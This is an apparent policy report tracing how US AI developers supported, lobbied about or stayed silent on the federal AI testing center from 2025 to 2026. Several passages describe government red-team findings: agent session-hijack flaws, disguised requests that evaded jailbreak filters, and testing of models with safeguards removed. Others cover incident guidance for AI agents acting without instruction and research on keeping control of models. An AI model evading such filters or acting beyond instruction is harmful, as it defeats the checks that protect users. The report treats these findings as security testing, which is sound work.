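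When the British government renamed its own institute in February, it said the office would no longer focus on bias or disinformation (Fortune, 2025). Lutnick's center had the same emphasis on security and the same omissions. At the Paris summit, Vance had urged other governments to regulate AI less. That is a more direct source for the center's task of opposing foreign rules than Google's request, which was for a more cooperative arrangement in which other countries would accept the results of American tests.

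The tests of foreign systems are harder to trace to an earlier mandate. OpenAI had asked the government to compare American models with competitors' and to check foreign ones for back doors, and Lutnick's list includes both. Anthropic had also asked for the capacity to test foreign models quickly. But American officials had worried about back doors in Chinese telecommunications equipment for years, and could easily have extended that concern to AI without either company suggesting it. Lutnick's reference to agreements with "evaluators" fits Google's request that the government help private evaluation companies get established, but his wording is too brief to show that he had that request in mind.

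The strongest sign that the department paid attention to industry is its reply to the 10 March letter, published by i2Coalition (2025), in which the signatories offered to help Lutnick develop the new approach they recommended. Craig Burkhardt, the acting director of NIST, answered SIIA around the time of the renaming and thanked it for supporting NIST's AI work, so the letter did reach senior officials. As SIIA describes it, the reply did not credit the association with any part of the new mandate.

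The developers also did not get several things they had asked for. OpenAI wanted relief from state laws in return for cooperation, but the June statement offered none, and senators removed the proposed moratorium on such laws from the budget bill about a month later. Lutnick assigned the center only "unclassified" evaluations, so Anthropic's request for classified computing remained unanswered. The center's list of tasks also omitted the closer coordination with the British institute that the Frontier Model Forum had requested.

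The renamed office could continue voluntary testing of the developers' models, which all of them except xAI had supported in some form. There is little evidence that their March comments caused this outcome. The administration could have produced almost all of the mandate by taking the institute's existing security work, removing what conflicted with Trump's January order, and adding its own concerns about China and foreign regulation.

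## July to December 2025: the firms endorse the center and keep working with it

On 23 July 2025, seven weeks after Lutnick renamed the office, the White House published its AI Action Plan and gave the center a much longer list of tasks. Anthropic praised the center by name and encouraged the administration to keep investing in it. In September OpenAI and Anthropic described how the center's staff had helped them find and fix weaknesses in their products. In October OpenAI asked the White House to give the center enough staff, and again asked it to protect companies that worked with the center from state laws.

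### The center's place in the plan

The plan named the center in more than a dozen recommendations, according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI policy documents. It called for the center to lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, "in partnership with frontier AI developers" and with agencies that understand cyberattacks and weapons. It also added radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons to the examples of risks Lutnick had given in June. The rationale was that American models were the most advanced, so their dangers would show what foreign adversaries could soon do.

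Some of the other tasks would help developers directly. The center was to work with the Defense Department, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies to help companies protect their AI work from hackers and disloyal employees. It would also join a research program on how models produce their answers, how people can keep control of them and how to make them resist manipulation. Research on control partly overlaps with system autonomy, a topic Lutnick had left off his list.

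The center would keep checking foreign systems for back doors. The White House also wanted it to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points or censor their answers.

Five months after NIST prepared to dismiss its newest employees, the AI Action Plan called on federal agencies, including the center, to prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers. The plan set no budget or staffing level for the center and did not ask Congress to write the center into law. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, welcomed the section on testing frontier models but cautioned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. NIST later renegotiated its testing agreements with developers to reflect the plan.

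OpenAI did not get the relief from state laws it had sought in March. America's AI Action Plan advised agencies to limit AI funding for states whose rules might make the money less effective, but also said the federal government should not interfere with a state's right to pass "prudent laws".

### What the developers said about the plan

The day after the plan appeared, the White House published *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), a press release collecting praise from dozens of companies and groups. It quotes Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and xAI, but not OpenAI, Google or Microsoft. OpenAI's reaction comes from a LinkedIn post by Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs. A journalist quoted the post in an article excerpted by AI Now, an independent research institute, and added that OpenAI had not answered a request for comment.

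| Developer | Known public reaction to the plan | Center mentioned? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | praised the plans for infrastructure, federal use of AI and safety testing; wanted transparency rules and stricter chip export controls | yes |
| OpenAI | expected the plan to "fuel growth, opportunity, and innovation" | not in the quoted passage |
| Amazon | supported consistent standards and work at state and federal level | not in the quoted passage |
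| Meta | called the plan a "bold step" toward the right regulatory environment | not in the quoted passage |
| xAI | called it a "positive step toward removing regulatory barriers" | not in the quoted passage |
| Google | no statement located | unknown |
| Microsoft | no statement located | unknown |

These short quotations are poor evidence that a company ignored the center, because the White House chose which passages to print. It cut the middle of Anthropic's statement, including the paragraphs on the center, transparency rules, state laws and chip sales to China. Amazon, Meta or xAI may have said more elsewhere.

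Victoria Espinel, chief executive of the software association BSA, which had welcomed the renaming, said the plan reinforced the roles of the center and NIST in developing standards and evaluation tools. She considered this work a foundation for governing AI at home and cooperating on it abroad. ITI, SIIA and TechNet also praised the plan, but the White House's quotations from them do not mention the center.

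Anthropic published its full response the day the plan was released. The company was glad that the administration had affirmed the center's "important work" on testing frontier models and encouraged officials to "continue to invest" in the center. It repeated its March warning about biological weapons and credited the center with a leading role in developing tests for such risks.

Anthropic also advised the center to focus on the most acute national security risks AI might pose, which fit the narrower mandate. Anthropic did not mention the dropped work on bias and rights, Kelly's departure or the threatened layoffs. It did not propose a funding amount for the center, although it had signed the May budget letter, and it did not ask for a statute.

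Anthropic mainly complained that the plan contained no transparency requirements. It wanted to require leading developers to report publicly on their safety tests and their models' capabilities, under standards that outsiders could verify. It also objected to the administration's decision to let Nvidia sell H20 chips to China. Since Anthropic criticized the White House on these subjects, fear of giving offense does not fully explain its silence about what the center had lost. It may have seen little to gain from complaining about a renaming that had left the security tests in place.

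### The September posts

On 12 September, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the center and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. The two governments' testers had acted as "red teams", attacking the companies' systems to find weaknesses before criminals or hostile states did.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the center's main contribution, a test of ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer and use websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI gave the center's staff early access to learn how the system worked, and in July they attacked the released version. They found two previously unknown flaws that, under certain circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. They at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws harmless, but they found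 with further work that this was wrong. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

The British institute worked on a different problem, the safeguards that stop people from using OpenAI's models to develop biological weapons. Starting in May, it tested these safeguards in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI's next major model. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some restrictions removed, internal policy guidance and the reasoning of the models that monitor users' requests. The institute's testers met OpenAI's staff about once a week and submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed its products, how it enforced its policies and how it trained its filters.

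Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) concerns the filters it uses to detect attempts to get around its models' restrictions. US and UK government testers examined versions of these filters before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave the testers access to models with every level of protection, including none, and documents on the design and known weaknesses of its safeguards. The testers could also see how the filters scored each request, and they communicated daily with Anthropic's staff at critical times.

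The testers found several ways to disguise harmful requests so the filters missed them. Anthropic fixed some of these weaknesses individually and redesigned its safeguards to deal with a broader class of attacks. When it published the post, it was still making improvements based on the testers' most recent discovery.

OpenAI's post is better evidence of what the American center achieved, because it separates the work of the two governments. Anthropic mostly credits them jointly, so it isn't clear which office found which weakness. Both companies chose what to disclose, and neither said whether it had rejected any of the center's recommendations. Still, the testers found flaws that the companies' own staff had missed, and the companies acted on them. After the turmoil of the spring, the center had kept enough expertise to do difficult technical work.

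The posts also show that cooperation with Britain had continued, although Lutnick's June list of tasks did not include it. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, published the same day, praised the partnership with the center and did not thank politicians from either government. The matching dates suggest that the companies and the two offices coordinated their publications.

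### What the posts did for the center and the companies

The center could use the posts as public proof that it was useful. On 25 September, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) linked to both and presented the work as part of the task Trump had given the center in the Action Plan. This gave the administration credit for an office it had inherited. But the center's work with both companies had begun under the 2024 agreements, and it tested Claude Opus 4 before the plan existed. Crediting the administration was probably more useful to anyone defending the center's budget than giving an accurate chronology.

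The companies benefited too. OpenAI wrote that outside experts help it notice problems and that their analyses build "accountability and trust" in its systems. It also expected the work to increase AI adoption. Schwartz had made a similar point in *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government* about OpenAI's earlier promise to give the institute access to its models. He thought a government agency's approval would help the company win public trust, and that OpenAI would not want its competitors to get such approval first.

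Publishing the posts had only a small downside for the companies. Both admitted to flaws in products they were selling, but they could also report that they had fixed most of them. A company that praises its testers also advertises its own openness, and it can do so even if it would make no effort to save the office that employs them.

Neither company's September post asked Congress for money or a statute to support the center. Such a request would have been stronger evidence of advocacy, because the company would have been asking politicians for something they might refuse, on behalf of an office that would also serve its competitors. Anthropic's post thanked the center's staff, said their work had "materially improved" the company's security, and advocated voluntary testing by encouraging more developers to take part.

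### OpenAI's October submission

OpenAI went further on 27 October, when Lehane sent new proposals to Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office (Lehane, 2025). Most of the document concerns energy, factories and worker training, but its final part returns to the "front door" Lehane had proposed in March.

| Subject | March 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single federal contact point | "perhaps by reimagining the US AI Safety Institute" | "Equip the CAISI" to serve as one |
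| Resources | no request for the institute | "fully resourcing" the center with staff and technical capabilities |
| State laws to override | those on frontier model security | those on frontier model "security and safety" |
| Who would benefit | companies that join the federal partnership | companies that partner with the center |
| Role of the states | a source of conflicting rules | also useful for trying out policies on child safety, AI education and training |
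| Information | protection for what companies share | exemption of sensitive technical data from public records requests; annual reports on the center's work |

The word "perhaps" no longer appeared, and almost every recommendation about the front door now required the center to exist. Lehane wanted it to have experts on frontier models and to become a "lasting federal center of excellence". He also wanted it to compare foreign systems regularly with American ones, contribute to national security assessments and exchange technical information with the Frontier Model Forum.

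This was OpenAI's clearest known support for the office in 2025. OpenAI asked for resources, which it had not done in March, though it named no sum and did not ask Congress to establish the center in law. The request took much less political courage than a similar one would have in February. The administration had since renamed the center, expanded its tasks and made recruitment a priority, so OpenAI was asking officials to carry out their own policy.

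OpenAI also accepted the center's changed mandate and endorsed part of it. Lehane encouraged the center to guard against "burdensome international regulations", a task Lutnick had added in June, and did not ask it to resume its work on bias.

The bargain over state laws had not changed much. Lehane had added "safety" to the kinds of rules he wanted Congress to override, which could broaden the exemption, depending on how Congress defined the two words. The request also had a more immediate target than in March, a California bill requiring developers to disclose their safety testing practices. MLex's *OpenAI and Anthropic vulnerabilities found by US, UK safety institutes* (2025) noted in September that the state's legislature had just passed it.

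### Does voluntary testing displace binding rules?

A company that wants to avoid regulation has a good reason to support an office like the center. It can tell legislators that government experts already examine its models, even though the company can refuse the tests. According to this criticism, the companies support the center partly to keep stronger rules from passing.

Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of AI Now, said the Action Plan "reads like the wish list" of the largest AI companies. She was judging the whole plan, in which the center had a small part. Schwartz had warned more specifically that OpenAI's lobbying for favorable rules could undermine the institute's purpose.

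OpenAI's October submission is the best evidence from this period for the criticism. Lehane wanted Congress to exempt companies that joined a voluntary program from state laws. He also wrote that federal regulations "should not outpace consensus-based standards". The companies would help develop those standards, so they could influence how soon regulation came. If Congress had accepted both ideas, a developer could have escaped enforceable state duties before any federal duties replaced them.

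Lehane replied that state liability rules create uncertainty without improving national security, which he considered the federal government's responsibility. He argued that his proposal would let companies of all sizes develop advanced AI while continuing "critical safety testing". His reply is partly persuasive, because a state government is unlikely to match federal expertise on weapons or foreign intelligence. But a state does not need that expertise to require a company to disclose its safety practices. Lehane did not explain why a federal test should excuse a company from such a requirement.

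He was open to some federal regulation, but he wanted any new rules to set objectives without prescribing how to meet them, to protect companies that followed recognized standards and to expire unless the government renewed them. OpenAI preferred a voluntary system in 2025 but later wrote of working with Congress on mandatory national safety requirements.

The criticism fits Anthropic less well, because it did not treat the center's tests as a substitute for rules. Its July response praised the center but also asked for mandatory transparency. Anthropic shared the administration's concern about a patchwork of state laws and preferred a single national standard. But it opposed stopping states from acting on the dangers of powerful AI "if the federal government fails to act", and called the ten-year moratorium that Congress had considered "too blunt an instrument".

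Anthropic could have followed the rules it wanted fairly easily, since it already published a safety framework, as did OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Having to publish test results is also less demanding than having to let the government test a model before release. In March, Anthropic had raised the possibility of compulsory tests, but it did not do so again in July. Still, if Anthropic had supported the center only to prevent regulation, it would have had no reason to ask for new legal duties.

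The law firm Steptoe pointed out that the center's evaluations could also lead to new regulations, particularly if they reveal risks that existing law can address. The Action Plan had already suggested that regulators might use evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. A company that gives the center access to its models therefore takes a small risk that the results will be used to argue for regulating it.

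When access is voluntary, a company can withhold a model, and better testing cannot remove that weakness. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic later withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the British institute. The institute lost the chance to find problems in time for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch.

The companies' conduct supports the criticism less than OpenAI's lobbying does. OpenAI had cooperated with the office for more than a year without getting any relief from state laws, so it evidently had other reasons to cooperate.

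## 2026: whether the firms defended the center when it came under pressure again

In 2026 the center lost two directors, reportedly had to stop publishing its assessments of AI models, and came under closer White House control. OpenAI publicly asked for more money for the center and wanted it to lead federal work on AI safety, although the White House had put an intelligence agency in charge of evaluating the risks. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the center test their models, but did not respond when Reuters asked about the Commerce Department deleting the announcement. Anthropic kept its testing agreement through a serious dispute with the administration, and hostility toward the company was reportedly one reason the center lost a director.

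### Trade groups defend NIST's risk framework

In February, ten trade groups wrote to Lutnick about NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The Action Plan had called for removing the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, and lobbyists expected a revised version soon. Axios' *Industry urges Lutnick to keep AI risk framework* names BSA, TechNet and the Consumer Technology Association among the signatories, along with associations of bankers and car makers.

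The signatories called the framework "the ideal vehicle" for carrying out the administration's priorities. They argued that their members needed its common language and standards to adopt AI widely. Lobbyists told Axios that a broad rewrite could disrupt compliance work that companies had already put time and money into, and could prompt states to write their own frameworks.

As in March 2025, the associations defended NIST's work by presenting it as useful to Trump. This time they had a wider group of businesses behind them, because even a bank that doesn't train frontier models may use the framework to decide how its staff can use AI. The February letter is good evidence that industry will defend NIST guidance it relies on, but it doesn't show whether the same groups would defend the center, whose tests directly involve only a few developers.

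### Collin Burns lasts four days

In April, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House had him removed four days later, partly because the administration disliked Anthropic. Chris Fall, who had worked at the Energy Department and the White House science office, replaced him.

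White House officials had complained in 2025 about Anthropic's hiring of Elizabeth Kelly and other former Biden staff. Burns had instead moved from Anthropic to the government, but his background still counted against him. The center needs people who understand frontier models, and most places to learn this are companies it tests. Burns was not the only senior figure from a developer, since Paul Christiano, the center's head of AI safety, once led work on model alignment at OpenAI.

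Anthropic would have found it awkward to defend Burns, because a public protest might have confirmed the suspicion that he would favor his old employer. Its competitors may have been uneasy about giving unreleased models to an office run by a former Anthropic researcher. Neither Transformer nor Axios describes how any developer responded, so the episode is much better evidence of the administration's attitude to Anthropic than of the companies' attitude to the center.

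### The agreements of 5 May and the deleted announcement

On 5 May NIST announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding).

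NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the companies' agreements to let the center examine models before and after release. Developers often supplied versions with weakened or missing safeguards so that testers could see what the models could do. Experts from other agencies could take part. By then, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models still unavailable to the public.

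The agreements also supported testing in classified environments. This partly met Anthropic's March 2025 request, though NIST did not credit the company.

Google's signature is consistent with its 2025 request that NIST keep evaluating frontier models. It is unclear whether xAI's agreement replaced the unannounced one it signed before Biden left office. The May announcement does not name Meta or Amazon, both of which asked Congress in 2024 to make the institute permanent.

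The announcement came a day after reports that the administration was considering more oversight of AI, including clearance of new models before release. Companies that expected compulsory checks had a reason to show that voluntary ones were working. But the negotiations must have started earlier, so the reports cannot have prompted the three companies to negotiate.

Later in May the Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI* reports that the link first led to an error message and then to the center's home page. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the deletion to Reuters, and Google, Microsoft and xAI did not respond to its requests for comment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not commented on the deletion either, according to The Next Web.

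While the story was news, none of the three companies said publicly that its agreement was still in force, though a one-line statement would have reassured anyone who feared that the administration was giving up on testing. They may have seen no reason to explain a government web page, particularly if the center's staff had told them that nothing had changed. The department may also have wanted less publicity for the arrangement, because some federal officials had warned that foreign spies could target the government's access to unreleased models. Transformer later reported, citing two sources, that the center was still testing frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic had acted similarly in February 2025, when they kept their agreements and did not comment on the threat to the office.

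### The halt to publications and the export controls

In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of AI models, according to Transformer. Members of Congress began asking for an explanation in August.

The halt may not have been complete. In late November the center's home page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, listed an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released on 16 June. NIST may have published the assessment just before the halt, or officials may have made an exception for a foreign model. No official has described a rule that let the center publish the flaws of Chinese systems but not American ones, though such a rule would suit an administration worried about competition with China.

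The center's evaluations also seem to have had little influence on the administration's two most important decisions about particular models. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer attributes the Anthropic decision to a struggle among people close to Trump, including David Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles. The center appears to have tested one of the models only days before the model went offline. Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities and later met with Anthropic.

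The companies also gave the center little public credit in their own safety documents from this period. Transformer found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several weaknesses found by Britain's AI Security Institute but none found by the American center. In September 2025 both companies had published posts praising the center's work on their products. The center may have found less in 2026, since the British institute had more than three times its staff, or it may have asked the companies to keep its findings private. It is unclear from the documents alone which explanation is right, but they left the center without the kind of public proof of its usefulness that it had used in 2025.

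### OpenAI asks for a stronger civilian center

On 2 June OpenAI published a proposal for federal regulation of the most capable AI systems. The post introducing it, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), describes three parts. The first is a national framework based on what state safety laws have in common. The second is a stronger center, which would become the government's "primary institution for frontier AI safety". The third is a government-wide program to prepare for frontier AI threats to national security and public safety.

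OpenAI's proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), describes a broader range of dangers than the company's 2025 submissions did. It mentions cyberattacks and biological misuse, but also autonomy, alignment (whether AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and early signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Lutnick's mandate for the center had left out both autonomy and the word "safety".

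OpenAI was also disagreeing with the White House. Trump had issued an executive order on advanced AI that week, and the administration had put the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign electronic intelligence, in charge of evaluating the risks. OpenAI wanted civilian scientists at the center to evaluate them instead, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). This request was therefore politically riskier than OpenAI's October 2025 submission, which had mostly asked officials to carry out their own plan.

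OpenAI had its own reasons to prefer the center. Its staff had worked with the center since 2024, and a civilian agency can usually discuss its methods more openly than an intelligence agency can. OpenAI also took care to flatter the administration. Its later post *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* describes the center as "created under President Biden and strengthened under President Trump". By then Trump's White House had removed one of the center's directors after four days.

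OpenAI's position on state laws changed more. In 2025 it wanted Congress to exempt companies that worked with the center from state rules on frontier models. In 2026 it wanted similar rules written into federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the blueprint, describes this as "reverse federalism" and lists laws or bills from California, New York and Illinois among the models for the federal rules. OpenAI still wanted a single national system, and argued that similar laws in several large states would make one easier to establish. But under the 2026 proposal, companies would have had federal duties in place of the state ones.

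OpenAI had less to gain from the old bargain by then. Several large states had passed safety laws, so it could no longer hope to prevent them all, and a federal law would at least spare it from following several at once. In October 2025 the company had still wanted regulation to wait for industry standards, but on 9 September 2026 it called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters.

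According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), OpenAI had also asked policymakers by August to give the center more money and support. OpenAI kept raising the subject after the White House had chosen the NSA, which makes its support harder to dismiss as an attempt to please the administration. The company had a commercial interest in uniform rules and a familiar tester. But officials could have met most of its 2025 requests by renaming or replacing the office, whereas in 2026 OpenAI asked them to build up the existing one.

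### Codification returns to Congress

On 25 June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for the AI Security and Innovation Act, Representative Obernolte's latest attempt to write the office into law. The bill would rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Congress had provided up to $10 million for 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

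Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew his amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. Transformer gives another reason, that a House rule capped the new spending the bill could authorize at $20 million. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove the cap on how many technical experts the center could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported more money but did not want the amount to endanger the bill.

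The bill would also require a study of whether to move the center out of NIST and whether it needed more powers. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had gone further in a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have had the center license and oversee private organizations that audit AI models. The draft would have required frontier developers to have a licensed auditor, but not to follow the auditor's recommendations.

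That draft combined a stronger center with preemption of many state AI laws, much as OpenAI had suggested in 2025. OpenAI had presented the link to preemption as a reason for companies to cooperate with the center, but it had become an obstacle to giving the center a legal basis. Transformer reported that the preemption provision was too broad for most Democrats and had all but ended the draft's chances in that Congress. The separate bill on the center did not have this problem in committee.

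Roll Call does not say which companies supported the June bill. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all endorsed Obernolte's 2024 version, and OpenAI had argued for durable federal institutions in a blueprint earlier in June. Opposition from any of the three is therefore unlikely, but these positions do not show how hard they lobbied for the bill or for the larger budget.

The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of the next Congress. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan was by then reworking the FRONTIER Act, another bill she had written with Obernolte, so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal law. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. A company that still wanted broad relief from state laws in return for cooperating with the center would find fewer allies in that Congress.

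Other lawmakers wanted the intelligence agencies to lead. On 10 November Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill to make developers submit certain powerful models to the NSA before release. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine them, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing them. The Commerce Department would write the rules, but the NSA would do the reviews, contrary to what OpenAI had proposed in June.

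### A hidden framework and a voluntary accord

In June, Trump ordered agencies to develop a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order ruled out compulsory licensing. The White House finalized the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News, so outsiders could not see how it divided the work between the center and the NSA or what participating companies were expected to do.

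On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* lists the companies as Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, the companies promised "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board. CBS News specifies only these three layers, and none is a test by the center.

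Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI also publicly supported independent firms that would check their companies' safety practices. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked the Associated Press what role would be left for government testing if the largest companies set up internal evaluations or hired outside evaluators.

Private and government tests can complement each other. An outside firm may have more staff and can examine a company's internal practices, while government testers can use secret intelligence about weapons and foreign hackers. But a developer can limit a private evaluator's access or end the contract, and can also refuse the center's voluntary tests. If companies and officials decide that private audits are sufficient, they will have less reason to pay for the center. The accord doesn't show that its signatories wanted this. Anthropic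 had argued for both outside testing and the institute in March 2025, and OpenAI was asking for a stronger center in the same months.

### The second renaming and the move toward the White House

Trump signed another order on the day of the accord, telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allowed. By 12 October the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The order almost certainly caused the change, though it is unclear who chose the new name or exactly when it took effect.

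Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* reports that Musk adopted the term in Trump's presence. Trump also said that "the biggest, the smartest, the greatest people" had made the change, apparently referring to the executives at the White House lunch that day. This is some evidence that at least Musk accepted the term, but it is not evidence that any company asked for the center's new name.

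The new name made little difference to the mandate. In late November the center's home page still listed the tasks Lutnick had assigned in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

A change in who directs the staff could matter more. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that three senior officials from the center would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the head of the science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A Commerce official said Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the center. Burns was removed around that time. In November, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement, in which the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices.

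Critics feared that officials might alter or suppress the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that staff closer to the president would have more influence and might get more money. The second view has some merit, since the center's tests had barely affected the decisions on Mythos and Fable. But greater access to Trump's advisers would do little for the public if the center could not publish what it told them.

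Fall had resigned in July after about three months. SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily. The center still had no permanent head in November. The Associated Press puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer estimates the center's funding for the year at about $15 million, which includes half of a $10 million federal loan spread over two years.

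The center continued to produce technical guidance. On 16 October it joined the NSA and the government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in publishing ten voluntary practices, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). The document covers incidents in which AI agents, which can act on their own to reach a goal, take significant actions that nobody told them to take. It advises developers to monitor agents for unexpected activity, shut down unwanted behavior, check containment before restarting and notify the government.

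With this document, the center returned to system autonomy, which Lutnick had left off his list. Developers may have contributed to the document. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* says a task group of NIST's consortium gave feedback on it. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI belonged to the consortium in 2026, but the article does not list the task group's members. Such technical help supports the center's work, even if the company providing it never comments on the center's leadership or budget.

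### The positions of 2025 and 2026 compared

The table compares the companies' known positions in 2025 with their documented dealings with the center, and with related policy, in 2026.

| Developer | Position in 2025 | Documented in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "reimagining" the institute, later full resources for the center; both tied to relief from state laws | renewed testing agreement; more money and a leading role for the center; federal rules based on state laws; accord |
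| Anthropic | "preserve" the institute; more money for NIST's AI work; continued investment in the center | renewed testing agreement; support for private evaluators; accord |
| Google | continue NIST's testing, without naming the institute | announced testing agreement; no response to Reuters on its deletion; accord |
| Microsoft | no known request about the institute | announced testing agreement; no response to Reuters on its deletion |
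| xAI | no known request about the institute; earlier agreement not announced | announced testing agreement; no response to Reuters on its deletion; accord |
| Meta | no known request about the institute | accord |
| Amazon | no known request about the institute | not named in the May agreements |

OpenAI's position changed the most, from proposing an optional role for the institute to arguing in detail that the center should be the leading federal body on AI safety. Google, Microsoft and xAI are better described as cooperating with the center than as defending it, because each gave it access to models but did not publicly explain or support the agreement when the department deleted the announcement.

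Anthropic made the clearest defense of the institute in March 2025. Its renewed testing agreement shows that it kept cooperating, but gives little indication of whether it also pressed officials or Congress to protect the center. Anthropic apparently lobbied on NIST's budget in 2025, and similar lobbying in 2026 could bring its record much closer to its earlier position. The first places to check would be lobbying reports, letters on the June bill and the company's submissions to officials.

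### What Anthropic's dispute says about fear of retaliation

The events of 2026 make it more plausible that the companies kept quiet in February 2025 because they feared losing contracts or influence. According to The Next Web, the administration removed Anthropic from a Pentagon AI contract over alleged safety-related constraints. The administration then removed Burns, partly because of hostility toward his former employer, and restricted exports of Anthropic's models.

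Some of these actions are stronger evidence of retaliation than others. The export controls may have reflected real concern about what the models could do, and Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. The Pentagon dispute concerned military contracting and had no known connection with the center. Burns's removal is the most relevant because it shows that hostility toward one company could directly damage the office that tested its models.

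It also suggests a different reason for silence. If officials already suspected the center of being too close to Anthropic, public praise from the company could have made the center's position worse. An Anthropic executive who wanted to protect the center might reasonably have left its defense to others. The public record would look the same if the company had stayed silent out of fear for its own interests, and only private messages or later accounts could distinguish the two motives.

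OpenAI's conduct is evidence against the idea that firms in general were afraid to speak up for the center. OpenAI contradicted the White House in June over who should evaluate frontier models and kept asking for more support for the center, yet it still had a place at the signing of the accord in September. The administration delayed GPT-5.6, but Transformer does not connect the delay with OpenAI's proposal. A company on better terms with Trump could evidently support the center in public without losing its access to him.

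Anthropic was in a weaker position, so OpenAI's experience may not have reassured it. The events of 2026 came too late to explain what the companies did in February 2025. At most, those events show that a company would have been right to take the risk of retaliation seriously. That risk fell most heavily on the developer that had asked most clearly for the government to keep the institute.
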